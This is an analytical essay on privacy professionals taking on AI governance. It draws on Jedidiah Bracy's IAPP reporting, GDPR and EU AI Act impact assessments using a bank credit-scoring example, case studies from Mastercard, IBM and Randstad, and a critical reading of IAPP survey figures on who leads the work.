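# Jedidiah Bracy on privacy professionals moving into AI governance

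## Who Bracy is and what he has said about the move into AI governance

Jedidiah Bracy is the editorial director of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) and the host of its Privacy Advisor Podcast. The IAPP is a non-profit membership body, founded in 2000, that trains and certifies people who look after personal data inside companies, public bodies and law firms. Since ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, many organisations have also given these people the job of overseeing AI. Bracy has covered this change as a reporter and interviewer, and the IAPP has built training, a certificate and conferences around it, so his own views are easy to confuse with those of the IAPP and his interviewees.

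According to the IAPP's profile page, *Jedidiah Bracy*, he oversees the association's news publications, its Daily Dashboard newsletter and five regional digests, as well as a team that publishes white papers, surveys, guidance and books. The association's research staff, however, write its surveys of who does AI governance work. An older speaker biography, RSA Conference's *Jedidiah Bracy*, describes him as publications editor, in charge of two of the IAPP's outlets and writing features for others. His current title still appeared in the notes to an episode of 27 March 2026 in Play Podcasts' directory entry *The Privacy Advisor Podcast*, which shows a total of 101 episodes since 2019.

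### Privacy work and AI governance

A privacy professional makes sure that an organisation handles personal data lawfully and fairly. Much of the work involves keeping records and asking colleagues questions. If an employer wants to buy software that ranks job applicants, for instance, the privacy office adds the software to its data inventory, a running record of what personal data the organisation holds, where it came from, who can see it and when it is due for deletion. Before anyone uses the software, the office writes a data protection impact assessment, which reviews the risks to applicants. It also checks the vendor's contract for terms such as whether the vendor may keep the CVs and train its own products on them. If the vendor later leaks the CVs, the office works out which data was exposed and whom to tell. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation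 generally has 72 hours from learning of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

AI governance is the set of policies, reviews and assigned duties by which an organisation controls how it builds, buys and uses AI. For the same ranking software, it covers questions that a privacy review may never reach: whether the organisation lets software rank people at all, what proof of accuracy the vendor must provide, and who has the authority to turn the software off. It also covers systems that hold hardly any personal data, such as a model that predicts when a factory machine will break down. In *Intersection of privacy and AI governance*, IAPP staff drew the relationship as a Venn diagram, with some subjects common to both fields and others specific to one.

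Technical work on model safety is a separate occupation, in which researchers change or examine the model itself. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, study its internal computations, or test whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. An AI governance officer usually can't do any of this. The officer decides which test results the organisation must see before it uses a model, and who is accountable for the decision to use it.

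### Reports and interviews, 2023 and 2024

Bracy has said little himself about privacy staff taking on AI, and most of it is a sentence or two introducing an interview with someone else. The IAPP's list of his work, which runs to 2024, includes opinion columns on Ukraine, the twentieth anniversary of 9/11 and a moment at a soccer match. But the regular "Notes from the IAPP Editorial Director" on that list stop in the autumn of 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's release, and none of the later titles is for a column about who should govern AI.

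Most of the podcast introductions refer to Bracy in the third person, but a few switch to "I caught up with", which suggests that he writes them himself. It seems fair to treat them as his words, though a colleague may have helped write any one of them.

Bracy's relevant work starts with an episode of The Privacy Advisor Podcast (2023), released on 24 February, in which he interviewed Reva Schwartz, a research scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had just published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that design, deploy or use AI, which Congress had requested in a 2020 law. The framework groups the work under four verbs: govern, map, measure and manage. In the introduction to *NIST's Reva Schwartz on the new AI Risk Management Framework*, the IAPP says the episode will cover how organisations should approach the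 framework, but doesn't mention which department should do so. (It also wrongly gives ChatGPT as an example of an open-source system.) Bracy interviewed Schwartz again for The Privacy Advisor Podcast (2024), about a NIST programme that measures how AI systems work in real settings.

*As generative AI grows in popularity, privacy regulators chime in* (IAPP, 2023), Bracy's April 2023 report from the IAPP's Global Privacy Summit in Washington, opens with the claim that the growth of generative AI "is getting the attention of the privacy profession". The rest is mostly about regulators. Italy's data protection authority had temporarily banned ChatGPT the week before, alleging that OpenAI did not check users' ages and had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the system. During the summit keynote by the AI commentator Nina Schick, Canada's privacy commissioner also announced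 an investigation, after a complaint that ChatGPT had collected and disclosed personal information without consent. Schick predicted that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2025. Bracy ended the report with his own forecast that regulatory enforcement and litigation would grow along with the systems' popularity.

"Getting the attention" is a weak claim, and he did not go further. Still, the events he reported help explain why privacy offices became involved in AI so early. Data protection authorities could open a case against OpenAI under laws already in force, while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, and a company normally sends a letter from such an authority to its privacy office. Bracy did not draw this inference himself. *US Senate hearing showcases consensus for AI guardrails*, his IAPP article on a hearing the next month, also touches on existing law. It reports the scientist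 Gary Marcus's idea of an international AI agency and a promise from Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, to "vigorously enforce" the statutes the commission already had.

On 12 October 2023 the IAPP appointed Ashley Casovan as the first managing director of its AI Governance Center, which handles training, research and events in the field. It also made her its "primary thought leader and public voice" on AI governance, so she is a better source than Bracy for the association's official position since then.

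Three weeks later the IAPP held its first AI Governance Global conference, in Boston, and Bracy reported on it in the IAPP's *US policymakers, regulators discuss future of AI regulation at AIGG*. He called it "a first-of-its-kind conference focused on the professionalization of AI governance". He asserts little here, since he is describing the theme of his employer's event and assumes that the work was becoming a profession.

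The remarks about staffing in the same article came from officials on a panel. Russell Hanser of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had gathered more than 1,400 public comments on AI accountability, saw a need for properly trained auditors and expected "a set of jobs that are highly nascent". Nik Marda, of the White House's science and technology office, agreed that companies, outside auditors and government regulators would all need new people, and pointed to the money for training and easier immigration in that week's executive order on AI. In Bracy's account, neither suggested privacy professionals for these jobs. The one concrete link to privacy ran from AI governance to privacy, the reverse of the usual account. Vinhcent Le, a board member of the California Privacy Protection Agency, said NIST's AI framework had helped shape the agency's requirements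 for risk assessments.

During these years Bracy also followed the EU AI Act from the parliamentary negotiations to the member states' approval. He interviewed the lawmaker Dragoș Tudorache, the parliamentary adviser Kai Zenner and the journalist Luca Bertuzzi on the IAPP's *The Privacy Advisor Podcast*.

His wording changed between his year-end episodes for 2023 and 2024. The introduction to the December 2023 episode lists "the dramatic rise of AI governance" among many items of the year's privacy news. A year later, in the episode notes on Play Podcasts, he wrote that 2024 had kept "privacy and AI governance pros very busy", addressing the two groups together without saying whether they were the same people.

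### The interview with Ashley Casovan

Bracy came closest to discussing the move from privacy into AI governance in *What makes an AI governance professional*, a 45-minute podcast conversation with Casovan released on 5 September 2025. In it he asks, "What skills are required and what is she seeing in this evolving profession?"

The IAPP published the conversation as audio. The episode page has the introduction and a link to the recording but no transcript or summary, so the written record includes Bracy's questions but not Casovan's answers.

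The question about skills left Casovan free to say that a good privacy professional already has most of what the job needs, or hardly any of it. But the phrase "evolving profession" assumes that AI governance is a profession. Someone who thinks of it as a set of tasks that lawyers, engineers and privacy staff divide among themselves would want to dispute the wording before answering. Bracy doesn't argue for the word "profession", and nobody would expect him to in an introduction this short, but a reader can't cite the phrase as something he found out.

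The rest of the introduction explains that the IAPP had widened its mission about a year earlier to include AI governance, digital responsibility and cybersecurity law. Casovan's centre was contributing to the association's training, certification and conferences, and to a textbook not yet published. She was also still drafting a framework of the skills AI governance requires when Bracy, an IAPP employee, asked her what skills the job needs.

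Even the full interview could establish only so much, because the host and guest worked for the same organisation, which sold courses and a certificate in the field they were discussing. The episode also counted towards the continuing-education credits that holders of professional certificates collect. An employer who had tried to hire for the role, or a sceptic about certification, would have tested the premise more.

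Casovan's career fits badly with the idea that AI governance grows out of data protection practice. Before joining the IAPP to lead its work on AI governance, she ran the Responsible AI Institute, and before that she was director of data architecture and innovation in the Canadian government. Neither is a privacy post by its title. One career proves little, but the IAPP did not pick a career privacy officer for the role. *Ashley Casovan* (2025), an interview on another podcast, The Road to Accountable AI, has the subtitle "From Privacy Practice to AI Governance", which describes the IAPP's route better than hers.

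Casovan also made the stronger statement that the two fields are merging. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, a column on the IAPP's 2026 Global Summit, she wrote that AI governance no longer seemed like an addition to a privacy conference, and that participants' questions had become more specific. She was judging her own organisation's event, based on its sessions and hallway conversations.

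### Bolinger, Zefo and the 2026 episodes

Two other interviews from 2025 are about the privacy profession and touch only lightly on AI. On 15 August, three weeks before the Casovan episode, the podcast released a conversation that Bracy had recorded earlier in the year with Stephen Bolinger, a London privacy lawyer who had made a documentary about the field. In *Behind the camera with 'Privacy People' documentarian and privacy pro Stephen Bolinger*, Bracy describes a profession that is passing "the quarter-century mark" and entering "a brave new world of artificial intelligence and digital entropy". He is describing the world around privacy professionals, not putting them in charge of AI. A quarter-century is the age of the IAPP, but the work is a good deal older, as Bracy's 2023 interview with Martin Abrams covered a career of more than 40 years in information policy.

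Bolinger's film, announced on 5 December in his press release for Privacy People (2025), is about what privacy is and who protects it. His credentials are more relevant to the present subject than the introduction is. He now holds the IAPP's AI governance certificate as well as several privacy ones, so he has made the move, at least in his qualifications. He also discussed the growth of privacy work beyond legal compliance with a different interviewer, in *Is privacy dead or are we redefining it* from the consultancy Red Clover Advisors.

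On 3 October the podcast released *On leadership in digital governance*, Bracy's interview with Ruby Zefo, who became Uber's first chief privacy officer in 2018 and had announced her retirement from the company. Bracy introduces it as a talk about building a privacy team while the number of digital laws rose around the world. His introduction presents Zefo's career as a privacy career and never mentions AI. Only the title points beyond privacy, with "digital governance", the IAPP's umbrella term for privacy, AI governance, cybersecurity and related oversight.

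LaCasse, a staff writer at the IAPP, hosted in place of Bracy for the podcast's next episode on AI governance, in November 2025 (*Guest pod*). His guests were two practitioners who help companies with AI governance.

Privacy professionals' move into AI governance takes up a small share of Bracy's output, as a dated episode list for the IAPP's *The Privacy Advisor Podcast* shows. The list has 30 episodes from March 2023 to January 2026. Twelve have AI in the title, and most of those are about legislation or testing. Only the Casovan interview has a title about who does AI governance work.

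Bracy did not return to that question in the 2026 episodes. Play Podcasts lists six of them up to 10 April, on topics including data protection law in India and Vietnam, transatlantic data transfers and the enforcement of California's privacy law. The most relevant, on 10 March, is with Jevan Hutson, a law lecturer at the University of Washington. It covers machine unlearning, a group of techniques for removing the influence of someone's data from a model already trained on it. In his introduction, Bracy observes that AI systems' demand for data often conflicts with the privacy law principles of collecting no more data than necessary and using it only for the stated purpose. He then presents unlearning as an addition to the "tool belts" of practitioners and regulators. In other words, he assumes that people who handle deletion requests will have to deal with trained models, which is a narrower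 and more practical claim than anything he has said about a new profession.

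## Which parts of data protection practice carry over to AI

The case that privacy professionals are well placed to govern AI comes from Bracy's employer more than from Bracy. In the letter that announced its AI Governance Center in May 2023, the IAPP told members that they had "transferrable experience, skills and expertise" to build on, and that many of them were already doing the work. Its president, J. Trevor Hughes, credited them with "massively transferable skills" in Tech Brew's *Big Tech execs to advise on ‘upskilling’ for AI governance*. Written out in full, the argument runs:

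1. AI systems often use personal data.
2. Privacy teams already review new uses of data, keep inventories of it and check vendors.
3. The skills behind that work transfer to AI.
4. So privacy teams are a sound base for AI governance.

The IAPP stated the third step and supported the second with survey figures on companies that had extended their privacy programmes to AI. Neither the letter nor Hughes's interview contains the first step, but the argument depends on it because internal auditors also review projects, keep records and check suppliers. The obvious reason to choose privacy staff over auditors is that AI uses the kind of data that privacy staff look after.

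"Sound base" could mean that a privacy team is a sensible place to start because its forms and meetings already exist, or that it ought to lead. The 2023 statements support only the first, weaker reading, since the IAPP also asked members to warn their teams that they needed broader skills.

Bracy's framing includes the first step and, in his introduction on machine unlearning, a little of the third. He has not argued that privacy skills transfer in general, or that privacy teams should be in charge.

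### A credit-scoring model under Article 35

Suppose a bank wants to buy a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. The model scores each applicant on income, debts and account history, and the bank would refuse anyone below a cut-off.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when a planned use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. One of its examples is systematic automated evaluation that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and a refused loan fits easily. The bank has to describe the planned use and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to applicants and set out what it will do about them. In practice the privacy officer asks questions like these:

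- What will the bank use the score for? If the bank approves the model for loan applications and the marketing department later wants the scores for a credit card offer, the written purpose gives the officer grounds to object.
- Where does the data come from, and does the model need all of it? The officer checks that the credit bureau may lawfully pass on its records, and asks what the model would lose without, say, the applicant's postcode.
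- How long does the bank keep the data? The answer has to cover copies in the vendor's logs and in any training set, as well as the application file.
- May the vendor use the data to train products for other banks?
- What can applicants do about a score? They can ask to see their data and correct it. If software alone refuses them, they can generally ask for a person to look at the case, and can contest the result.

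All of this carries over to AI with little change. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form that combines the data protection impact assessment with the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, has the usual headings for purpose, minimisation, storage and the rights of access and erasure. Of its headings on lawfulness, only the one on training AI would look out of place in an assessment of an ordinary customer database.

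### What the bank has to add

A model can be accurate overall and still fail one group of people badly, which a data inventory would not reveal. For example, a lender's model might assess 2,000 applicants who would all repay, half of them under 30. If it refuses 200 of the younger applicants and 80 of the older ones, it wrongly refuses 14% overall, but 20% of the younger group and 8% of the older group.

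The calculation is also hard because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its statisticians have to estimate that from similar applicants who got loans, or persuade the bank to lend to a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and wait to see who repays.

A data protection impact assessment is supposed to cover risks to people's rights, including discrimination, so a good privacy officer would ask about error rates by group. The officer might not know how to answer that question, though. Hughes, the main advocate of transferable skills, conceded to Tech Brew that privacy professionals had not traditionally dealt with algorithmic bias, fairness or testing for discrimination, and "do need to upskill into that world". He said the same of content moderation and intellectual property. For the scoring model, privacy professionals would mostly know which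 questions to ask and have the standing to hold up a purchase until someone answers them.

The bank also needs to know whether the score is valid, meaning that it measures what the bank thinks it does. The vendor may have trained the model on customers in another country to predict missed card payments within a year, while the bank wants to know who will repay a ten-year loan. In everyday privacy work, the GDPR's accuracy principle mostly means correcting wrong facts about a person, but a model can predict badly even when the facts it uses are correct.

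The model can also drift, which means it loses accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data. For example, it might predict that 3 in 100 borrowers will default, but 5 do after interest rates rise. Article 35 calls for a new review when the risk changes, but a written review won't detect the change. The bank therefore needs staff who compare predictions with repayments every month and who have agreed beforehand how large a gap would make them stop using the model.

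Human override is only partly new, because data protection law already gives people a right to ask for human review. But privacy paperwork rarely shows whether the override works. A loan officer may lack the time or authority to disagree with the score. An organization can test this by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many the officers catch.

These tests need to start early. In November 2026, IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reported a warning from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, that banks should test their scoring models for bias now, because the rules start in December 2027 and retraining takes months. There is also little official guidance on what counts as passing, so for now a bank has to choose its own measure of fairness and defend it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025),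 a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk AI had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management.

### Data minimisation against bias testing

The bank knows its applicants' ages but usually not their ethnicity, so someone has to obtain or estimate their ethnicity to find out whether the model treats an ethnic minority worse. A privacy officer would normally count not having that information as a success, because data minimisation means collecting no more than the purpose requires.

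IAPP staff acknowledged tensions of this kind in *The Intersection of Privacy and AI Governance* (2024), the comparison that includes the Venn diagram. Their example of a gap between the two fields is data minimisation versus data democratisation, which means opening up data to many people across an organisation. They also warned that the fields use the same words differently. Their own table treats "training" as common ground, even though the resources under that heading include both privacy courses for employees and articles on the data used to train a model.

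EU lawmakers have since dealt with the conflict over bias testing in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. The new Article 4a lets organisations use special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must then limit access to the data, pass it to nobody else, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it.

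Meeting nearly all of these conditions is ordinary privacy work, so the bank's statisticians can't lawfully begin without help from the privacy office or someone like it. That is a better argument for involving privacy staff than the general claim about skills. But the bank still might not run the test. A bank that builds its own model will have to look for bias once the high-risk rules apply, but Article 4a creates no such duty for a bank that buys one.

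### The fundamental rights assessment

The AI Act also has its own impact assessment, which certain deployers (organisations that use an AI system rather than make it) must complete before using a high-risk system. Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, so it applies to the bank. The bank will have to describe how and how often it will use the model, whom the model may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the bank will do if that harm occurs.

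The European Commission's *Article 27* reproduces the original wording, under which this assessment "shall complement" a data protection impact assessment that already meets some of the requirements. The European Union replaced that phrase in July 2026. A deployer may now refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy parts of it into the new one. The bank could probably reuse its account of the scoring model's purpose and the applicants. It would have to write much of the rest from scratch, especially on harm to particular groups and on oversight.

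The method for a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) should look familiar to a privacy officer. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which is advice for researchers and not official EU guidance, describes a process from planning, scoping and risk identification to risk analysis and management. A data protection impact assessment normally stays in the organisation's files unless a high risk remains, whereas the deployer of an AI system has to notify a market surveillance authority of the FRIA's results.

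The duty does not apply yet. The July amendment moved the start for systems like this one from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were late. It also exempts systems already on the market or in use by that date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that keeps its current model could therefore avoid the assessment for years, though this may depend largely on whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

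The form is still a draft. The European Commission, in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (16 November 2026), asks for comments by 15 January 2027 and invites deployers to try the questionnaire on one of their own systems.

### Mastercard, IBM and Randstad

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) describes several large companies that built AI governance out of privacy or legal teams well before any such duty. The IAPP produced the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and the companies themselves supplied the case studies.

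At Mastercard, the privacy and data strategy teams had worked together on GDPR compliance and saw early on that AI would need its own rules. In 2022, after almost five years of cooperation, the company merged them into an AI governance programme. The core team includes data scientists, lawyers and compliance officers. It screens AI projects across the company, concentrating on those that use personal information or could affect people, society or Mastercard's reputation. It calls in other specialists, such as an intellectual property lawyer, when needed. Potentially high-risk projects go to a council of senior leaders co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer.

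IBM assigned AI governance to its Chief Privacy Office, which it eventually renamed the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. The office had built a tool to track data protection impact assessments and GDPR compliance, and extended it to cover AI. Technical specialists had to adapt the tool, and IBM placed compliance specialists in its business units to help assess new systems. A separate AI Ethics Board makes policy decisions. IBM credits its existing privacy tools with a smooth transition, and expects to need more people who can do red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

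At Randstad, a recruitment company, the joint legal and data protection department noticed the legal implications of machine learning in 2018 and brought in the IT department. The company had its first set of AI principles in 2019. The legal and data protection department is still responsible for the work, in close cooperation with a data ethics function, and Randstad has no independent AI governance department. A working group handles daily work, a steering committee makes the main decisions, and the company has hired people with skills it lacked.

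These are good examples of companies starting with their privacy and legal teams. They are weaker evidence that the teams' existing skills were enough, since all three companies brought in people with other backgrounds. They also don't show that privacy was the best choice. Fuelle and Sentinella write that privacy and legal functions "ended up inheriting the responsibility", and that at Randstad it fell to whichever department first raised the issue with management.

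The same report describes a different arrangement at Boston Consulting Group, where a chief AI ethics officer and a council of senior executives oversee the process, and data protection is one of six kinds of risk that specialists assess for each project. Fuelle and Sentinella still conclude that privacy, or ethics and compliance, is probably the better choice to lead, largely because survey respondents in organisations where one of these leads felt more confident about complying with the AI Act. None of the case studies reports whether the reviews stopped a harmful system or caught a biased one.

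### Written rules and working controls

A privacy team can finish a review without changing anything about how a system runs. This is the weakness in the second premise, and Great Gu, chief information security officer in China for the consumer health company Haleon, addresses it from a security perspective in *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*. Gu wrote in September 2026 that most organisations already accept the privacy principles, and that the harder question is whether anything in the AI environment enforces them.

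Suppose the bank also gives its loan officers an assistant that searches internal documents and summarises a customer's file. The privacy team rules that the assistant must not use medical details that customers disclosed when asking for more time to pay. The rule has no effect until someone blocks the folders or masks the fields that contain those details. Gu would have the bank ask which documents the tool can search, whether it can retrieve more than the loan officer is entitled to see, and how long it keeps prompts and answers, which may contain personal data. Gu would also have the bank ask vendors, as older checklists do not, whether they delete a document's embeddings (the numerical representations of its text that the tool uses for searching) when the bank deletes the document.

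Gu still wants privacy teams to define what needs protection and why, and security teams to help build and test the controls. "None of these questions belongs neatly to one function," Gu writes. This is compatible with the IAPP's claim that privacy skills are useful, but it suggests that a privacy office taking on AI governance needs engineers who answer to it or at least cooperate with it.

### AI that uses no personal data

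The first premise is qualified by "often", and how much the exceptions matter depends on the business. Even at the bank, a coding assistant could introduce a security hole into the payment system, and a forecasting model could misjudge how a rise in interest rates would affect the bank's reserves. Either failure might hurt customers, but a review that starts with what personal data the system uses could miss both.

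The IAPP comparison assigns "personal data only" to privacy, and intellectual property and compute governance (control over the computing power that AI needs) to AI governance. The AI Act also covers more than data. In its 2026 amendment, the European Union lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as the risks specific to AI, and a system can have most of these without processing personal data. Article 27 exempts AI in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity or water supply, from the fundamental rights assessment, so a privacy officer at a power company can't use that assessment to move into AI governance.

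Mastercard and Randstad constantly handle personal information, which may be part of why their privacy and legal teams were a natural choice to oversee AI. A company that handles less of it, such as a maker of industrial pumps, would have less reason to do the same.

### Whether the two fields should mix

The lawyer Omer Tene has questioned the conclusion itself. In a 2025 column for the IAPP, Kris Klein, its country leader for Canada, recalls a LinkedIn post from a few years earlier in which Tene suggested that AI and privacy perhaps shouldn't mix as much as Hughes and others wanted. Klein thought his friend was partly being mischievous, and he doesn't give Tene's reasons. Klein replies that by 2025 the two fields had plainly intertwined, along with cybersecurity, and that the IAPP had dedicated staff for both AI and cybersecurity.

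Tene asked whether the fields should mix, but Klein replied that they have, citing in part how his own employer was organised. That doesn't show they should, since companies can merge two jobs to save money or because nobody else volunteered. A case like the credit-scoring model is a better reply to Tene, because the bank can't test for ethnic bias without handling data that privacy law protects most strictly. But Tene's suggestion looks sensible for software that controls a pump.

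## What the IAPP's surveys show about who does the work

Mastercard, IBM and Randstad are only three companies, so the main evidence of how common their arrangements are comes from the IAPP's own surveys. These contain three measures that are easy to mix up. If the bank with the credit-scoring model asks its privacy office to review AI purchases on top of its usual work, the office has added responsibility. If the bank makes the privacy office the one team that leads AI governance, the office has primary responsibility. If the bank advertises for an AI governance officer, it is hiring. According to the surveys, organisations most often give the privacy office extra work without putting it in charge or creating a new job.

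### The 2023 surveys

The earliest figure, which predates ChatGPT, comes from the IAPP's *Privacy and AI Governance Report*, produced with the consultancy FTI and published in January 2023. The report found that more than half of organisations were building AI governance on top of an existing privacy programme. It drew on interviews in six industries, and on workshops and survey sessions at an IAPP retreat in July 2022 with 120 "privacy thought leaders", including chief privacy officers, lawyers, product managers and some engineers. People who attend a privacy association's retreat don't reliably represent organisations in general.

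The finding also leaves out organisations that weren't designing an approach to AI governance. LaLonde and Kanthasamy's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* restates it as applying to respondents who were "designing AI governance approaches". The report adds that more than 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk, which an organisation can do by adding a page of questions to a form, whoever is in charge.

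LaLonde and Kanthasamy's report rests on a larger survey, sponsored by the consultancy EY. Between May and July 2023 the IAPP asked its members 43 questions and received more than 500 responses from over 50 countries. In December the IAPP (2023) announced that 57% of privacy functions had acquired additional responsibility for AI governance. An infographic that the IAPP (2024) published a month later reported instead that 63% of organisations had given their privacy function responsibility for AI governance, and that 16% had made it the lead.

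The IAPP's public material doesn't explain the gap between 57% and 63%. Perhaps the higher figure counts any responsibility, including the lead role, and the lower one counts only extra duties. The numbers add up if most of the privacy teams in the lead also described the work as an extra duty (57 + 16 − 10 = 63). Only the 16% figure measures how many privacy teams were in charge.

The same survey found that 60% of organisations had a dedicated AI governance function or would probably set one up within a year. That doesn't seem to have happened on nearly that scale. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, based on answers from a year later, says very few organisations had a stand-alone AI governance department, though some respondents in 2023 may have counted a few people inside an existing department as a "function". There was little sign of new jobs in 2023 either. In the IAPP's (2023)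 main report on that year's survey, 63% of respondents said no recruitment was under way (this figure is unrelated to the other 63%).

### The spring 2024 survey

In April and May 2024, the IAPP asked its members 78 questions, 25 of them about AI governance. More than 670 people in 45 countries answered. The IAPP used their answers in at least three publications: its *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024), a report on digital governance released the same year, and the profession report. When these reports agree, it is because they draw on the same people's answers.

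On added responsibility, the privacy report has three percentages that sound alike:

- 55% of respondents worked in a privacy function with AI governance duties.
- 68% had AI governance duties among those whose function had taken on any extra field, such as cybersecurity compliance or data ethics.
- 69% of chief privacy officers had acquired responsibility for AI governance.

The 55% and the 68% are nearly the same finding. The 68% covers only respondents who had taken on some extra field, about 80% of the total, and 68% of 80% is 54%. Captain Compliance's *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, a vendor's blog post, repeats the 68% as if it covered all privacy professionals.

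The profession report breaks down all three measures by department. The last column is the share of organisations recruiting an AI governance professional among those where that department leads.

| Department | Leads AI governance | Will have additional involvement | Recruiting where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | 57% | 8% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | 55% | 8% |
| IT | 17% | 52% | 7% |
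| Data governance | 10% | 44% | 8% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 35% | 21% |
| Security | 5% | 53% | 3% |

The 57% figures for privacy in 2023 and 2024 measure different things, so the match doesn't show that nothing had changed. The 2023 figure covers duties that privacy teams had already acquired, while the 2024 figure covers future involvement and leaves out organisations where privacy already led.

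Because of that exclusion, the first two columns can be added. Privacy either led AI governance or was going to help with it in about 79% of organisations, compared with 77% for legal and compliance, 69% for IT and 58% for security. Privacy teams were therefore very widely involved, but hardly more than legal and compliance teams, and they led in only 22% of organisations. That share was 16% in 2023, but the six-point rise is weak evidence of a real increase because different volunteers responded each year and the wording may have changed.

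### Hiring and the need for staff

Overall, 8% of organisations were recruiting an AI governance professional. The privacy report's figure of 23% is consistent with this because it covers only organisations that were recruiting at all. Since 62% had no recruitment plans, 23% of the remainder is about 9% of all organisations.

Budget size seems to matter more than which department leads. Among organisations with an AI governance budget under $100,000, 6% were recruiting for the role, compared with 38% of those with more than $5 million. About two-thirds of the organisations where the privacy team led AI governance had less than $100,000 for it. The median overall privacy budget had stayed at $375,000 for three years, while privacy teams took on AI and much other work.

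The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* also found that only 10 of 671 organisations expected to need no additional staff for AI governance in the next 12 months. An infographic for the report gives the share that "anticipate needing additional employees" as 98%, and adds that organisations expected to need to assign an average of 9.8 people to the work.

An organisation can "task" people it already employs, so the 9.8 people could be existing staff who each spend part of their week on AI reviews. It also isn't clear whether the average includes people who were already doing the work. Elsewhere, Fuelle and Sentinella write that most AI governance teams were small and that the data showed no sign of significant growth in 2025. This probably means that nearly everyone wanted more help but few had permission to hire it.

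### Whether privacy is the better choice to lead

Fuelle and Sentinella argue that privacy, or ethics and compliance, is "likely the better choice" to lead AI governance, based on how confident respondents were that their organisation could comply with the EU AI Act. Overall, 52% were somewhat or totally confident. The share was 67% where privacy led, 74% where ethics and compliance led, and 36% where IT led.

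The difference between privacy and IT is too large to be chance, but the other comparisons are much less reliable. Judging by percentages elsewhere in the report, ethics and compliance led in only about 30 organisations, so even in a random sample the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The report also calls internal audit a poor candidate because 38% of respondents in organisations where it led were not at all confident. But in another breakdown, every percentage for those organisations is a multiple of one-eighth, which suggests that there were eight of them and that the 38% is three people. The comparison also omits legal and compliance, which led as often as privacy did, so it can't show that privacy is a better choice than the legal department.

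A bigger problem is that respondents can be confident about compliance and still be wrong. The IAPP's privacy report calls confidence a possible "proxy measure" for privacy compliance, and there is some support for this. Among respondents who had no confidence in their organisation's privacy compliance, 76% worked somewhere that had suffered a data breach in the past year, compared with a little over half of all respondents. But a breach is itself a reason to lose confidence, and by 2024 privacy staff had six years of complaints, fines and breaches under the GDPR to learn from. The AI Act had not yet entered into force when they answered, so nobody had been inspected under it. EU lawmakers have since changed some of the rules that respondents felt ready for.

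People may also rate their own department favorably. The respondents were members of a privacy association, so many of them were presumably judging their own team where privacy led and another team where IT led.

The way the percentages are calculated may also exaggerate the gap. The 23% of respondents who said the AI Act did not apply to their organisation still count in the total. Two groups of 100 organisations could therefore report 72% and 40% confidence even if 80% of those covered by the Act were confident in both, because the Act didn't apply to 10 organisations in the first group and 50 in the second. This may have lowered the confidence figure for IT. It led in 17% of organisations overall but in 28% of those not using AI, and 46% of the non-users said the Act did not apply to them.

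Even if confidence measured compliance perfectly, the figures would not show that putting privacy in charge causes it. There are at least two other explanations:

- Organisations differ in size and in how much they use AI. Those where ethics and compliance led had an average of 43,460 employees, compared with 24,565 overall, and larger organisations tended to have larger AI governance budgets. Confidence was also higher among organisations that used AI, reaching 70% where they used it to deal with customers.
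- The influence could run the other way. A company that spent heavily on GDPR compliance probably has a strong privacy office. It is then more likely to give that office AI, and more likely to feel ready for another EU law. A company with a weak privacy office would not get the same result by copying the organisation chart.

These correlations are not enough to show which department should lead AI governance. Confidence was 68% where human resources was going to help with it, slightly higher than where privacy led, yet no organisation had chosen human resources to lead and nobody proposes that it should. Confidence was 54% where privacy was going to help rather than lead, almost the same as the average, and 60% where IT was going to help.

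IAPP members felt better prepared for the AI Act where the privacy office led the work than where IT did. That is a reason to look into IT-led programmes, where members also complained more often of having no clear mandate, but it is only a weak reason to move the work to the privacy office. Comparing what the programmes do would give better evidence, for instance how many AI systems each one missed in its inventory, or how often an outside auditor found that a team had ignored its own review.

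### Who answered

The IAPP invited its "global membership base" to take the 2024 survey, and participation was voluntary. It also advertised the following year's survey on its website, in an editor's note above *The increasing need to address digital governance* (Kanthasamy, 2025). Surveys conducted this way can provide a good deal of information about IAPP members but much less about organisations. An organisation with no privacy staff is unlikely to have an IAPP member to answer for it, and if its engineers govern AI, they probably never saw the questionnaire. Members whose jobs had just expanded to include AI may also have been keener to answer 78 questions than other members.

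These biases mostly inflate the figures for privacy. That makes the 22% more informative, because even in a sample recruited by a privacy association, more than three-quarters of organisations had not put the privacy team in charge. The 55% and 57% for added responsibility are harder to use, because it isn't clear how much lower they would be in a sample of ordinary companies.

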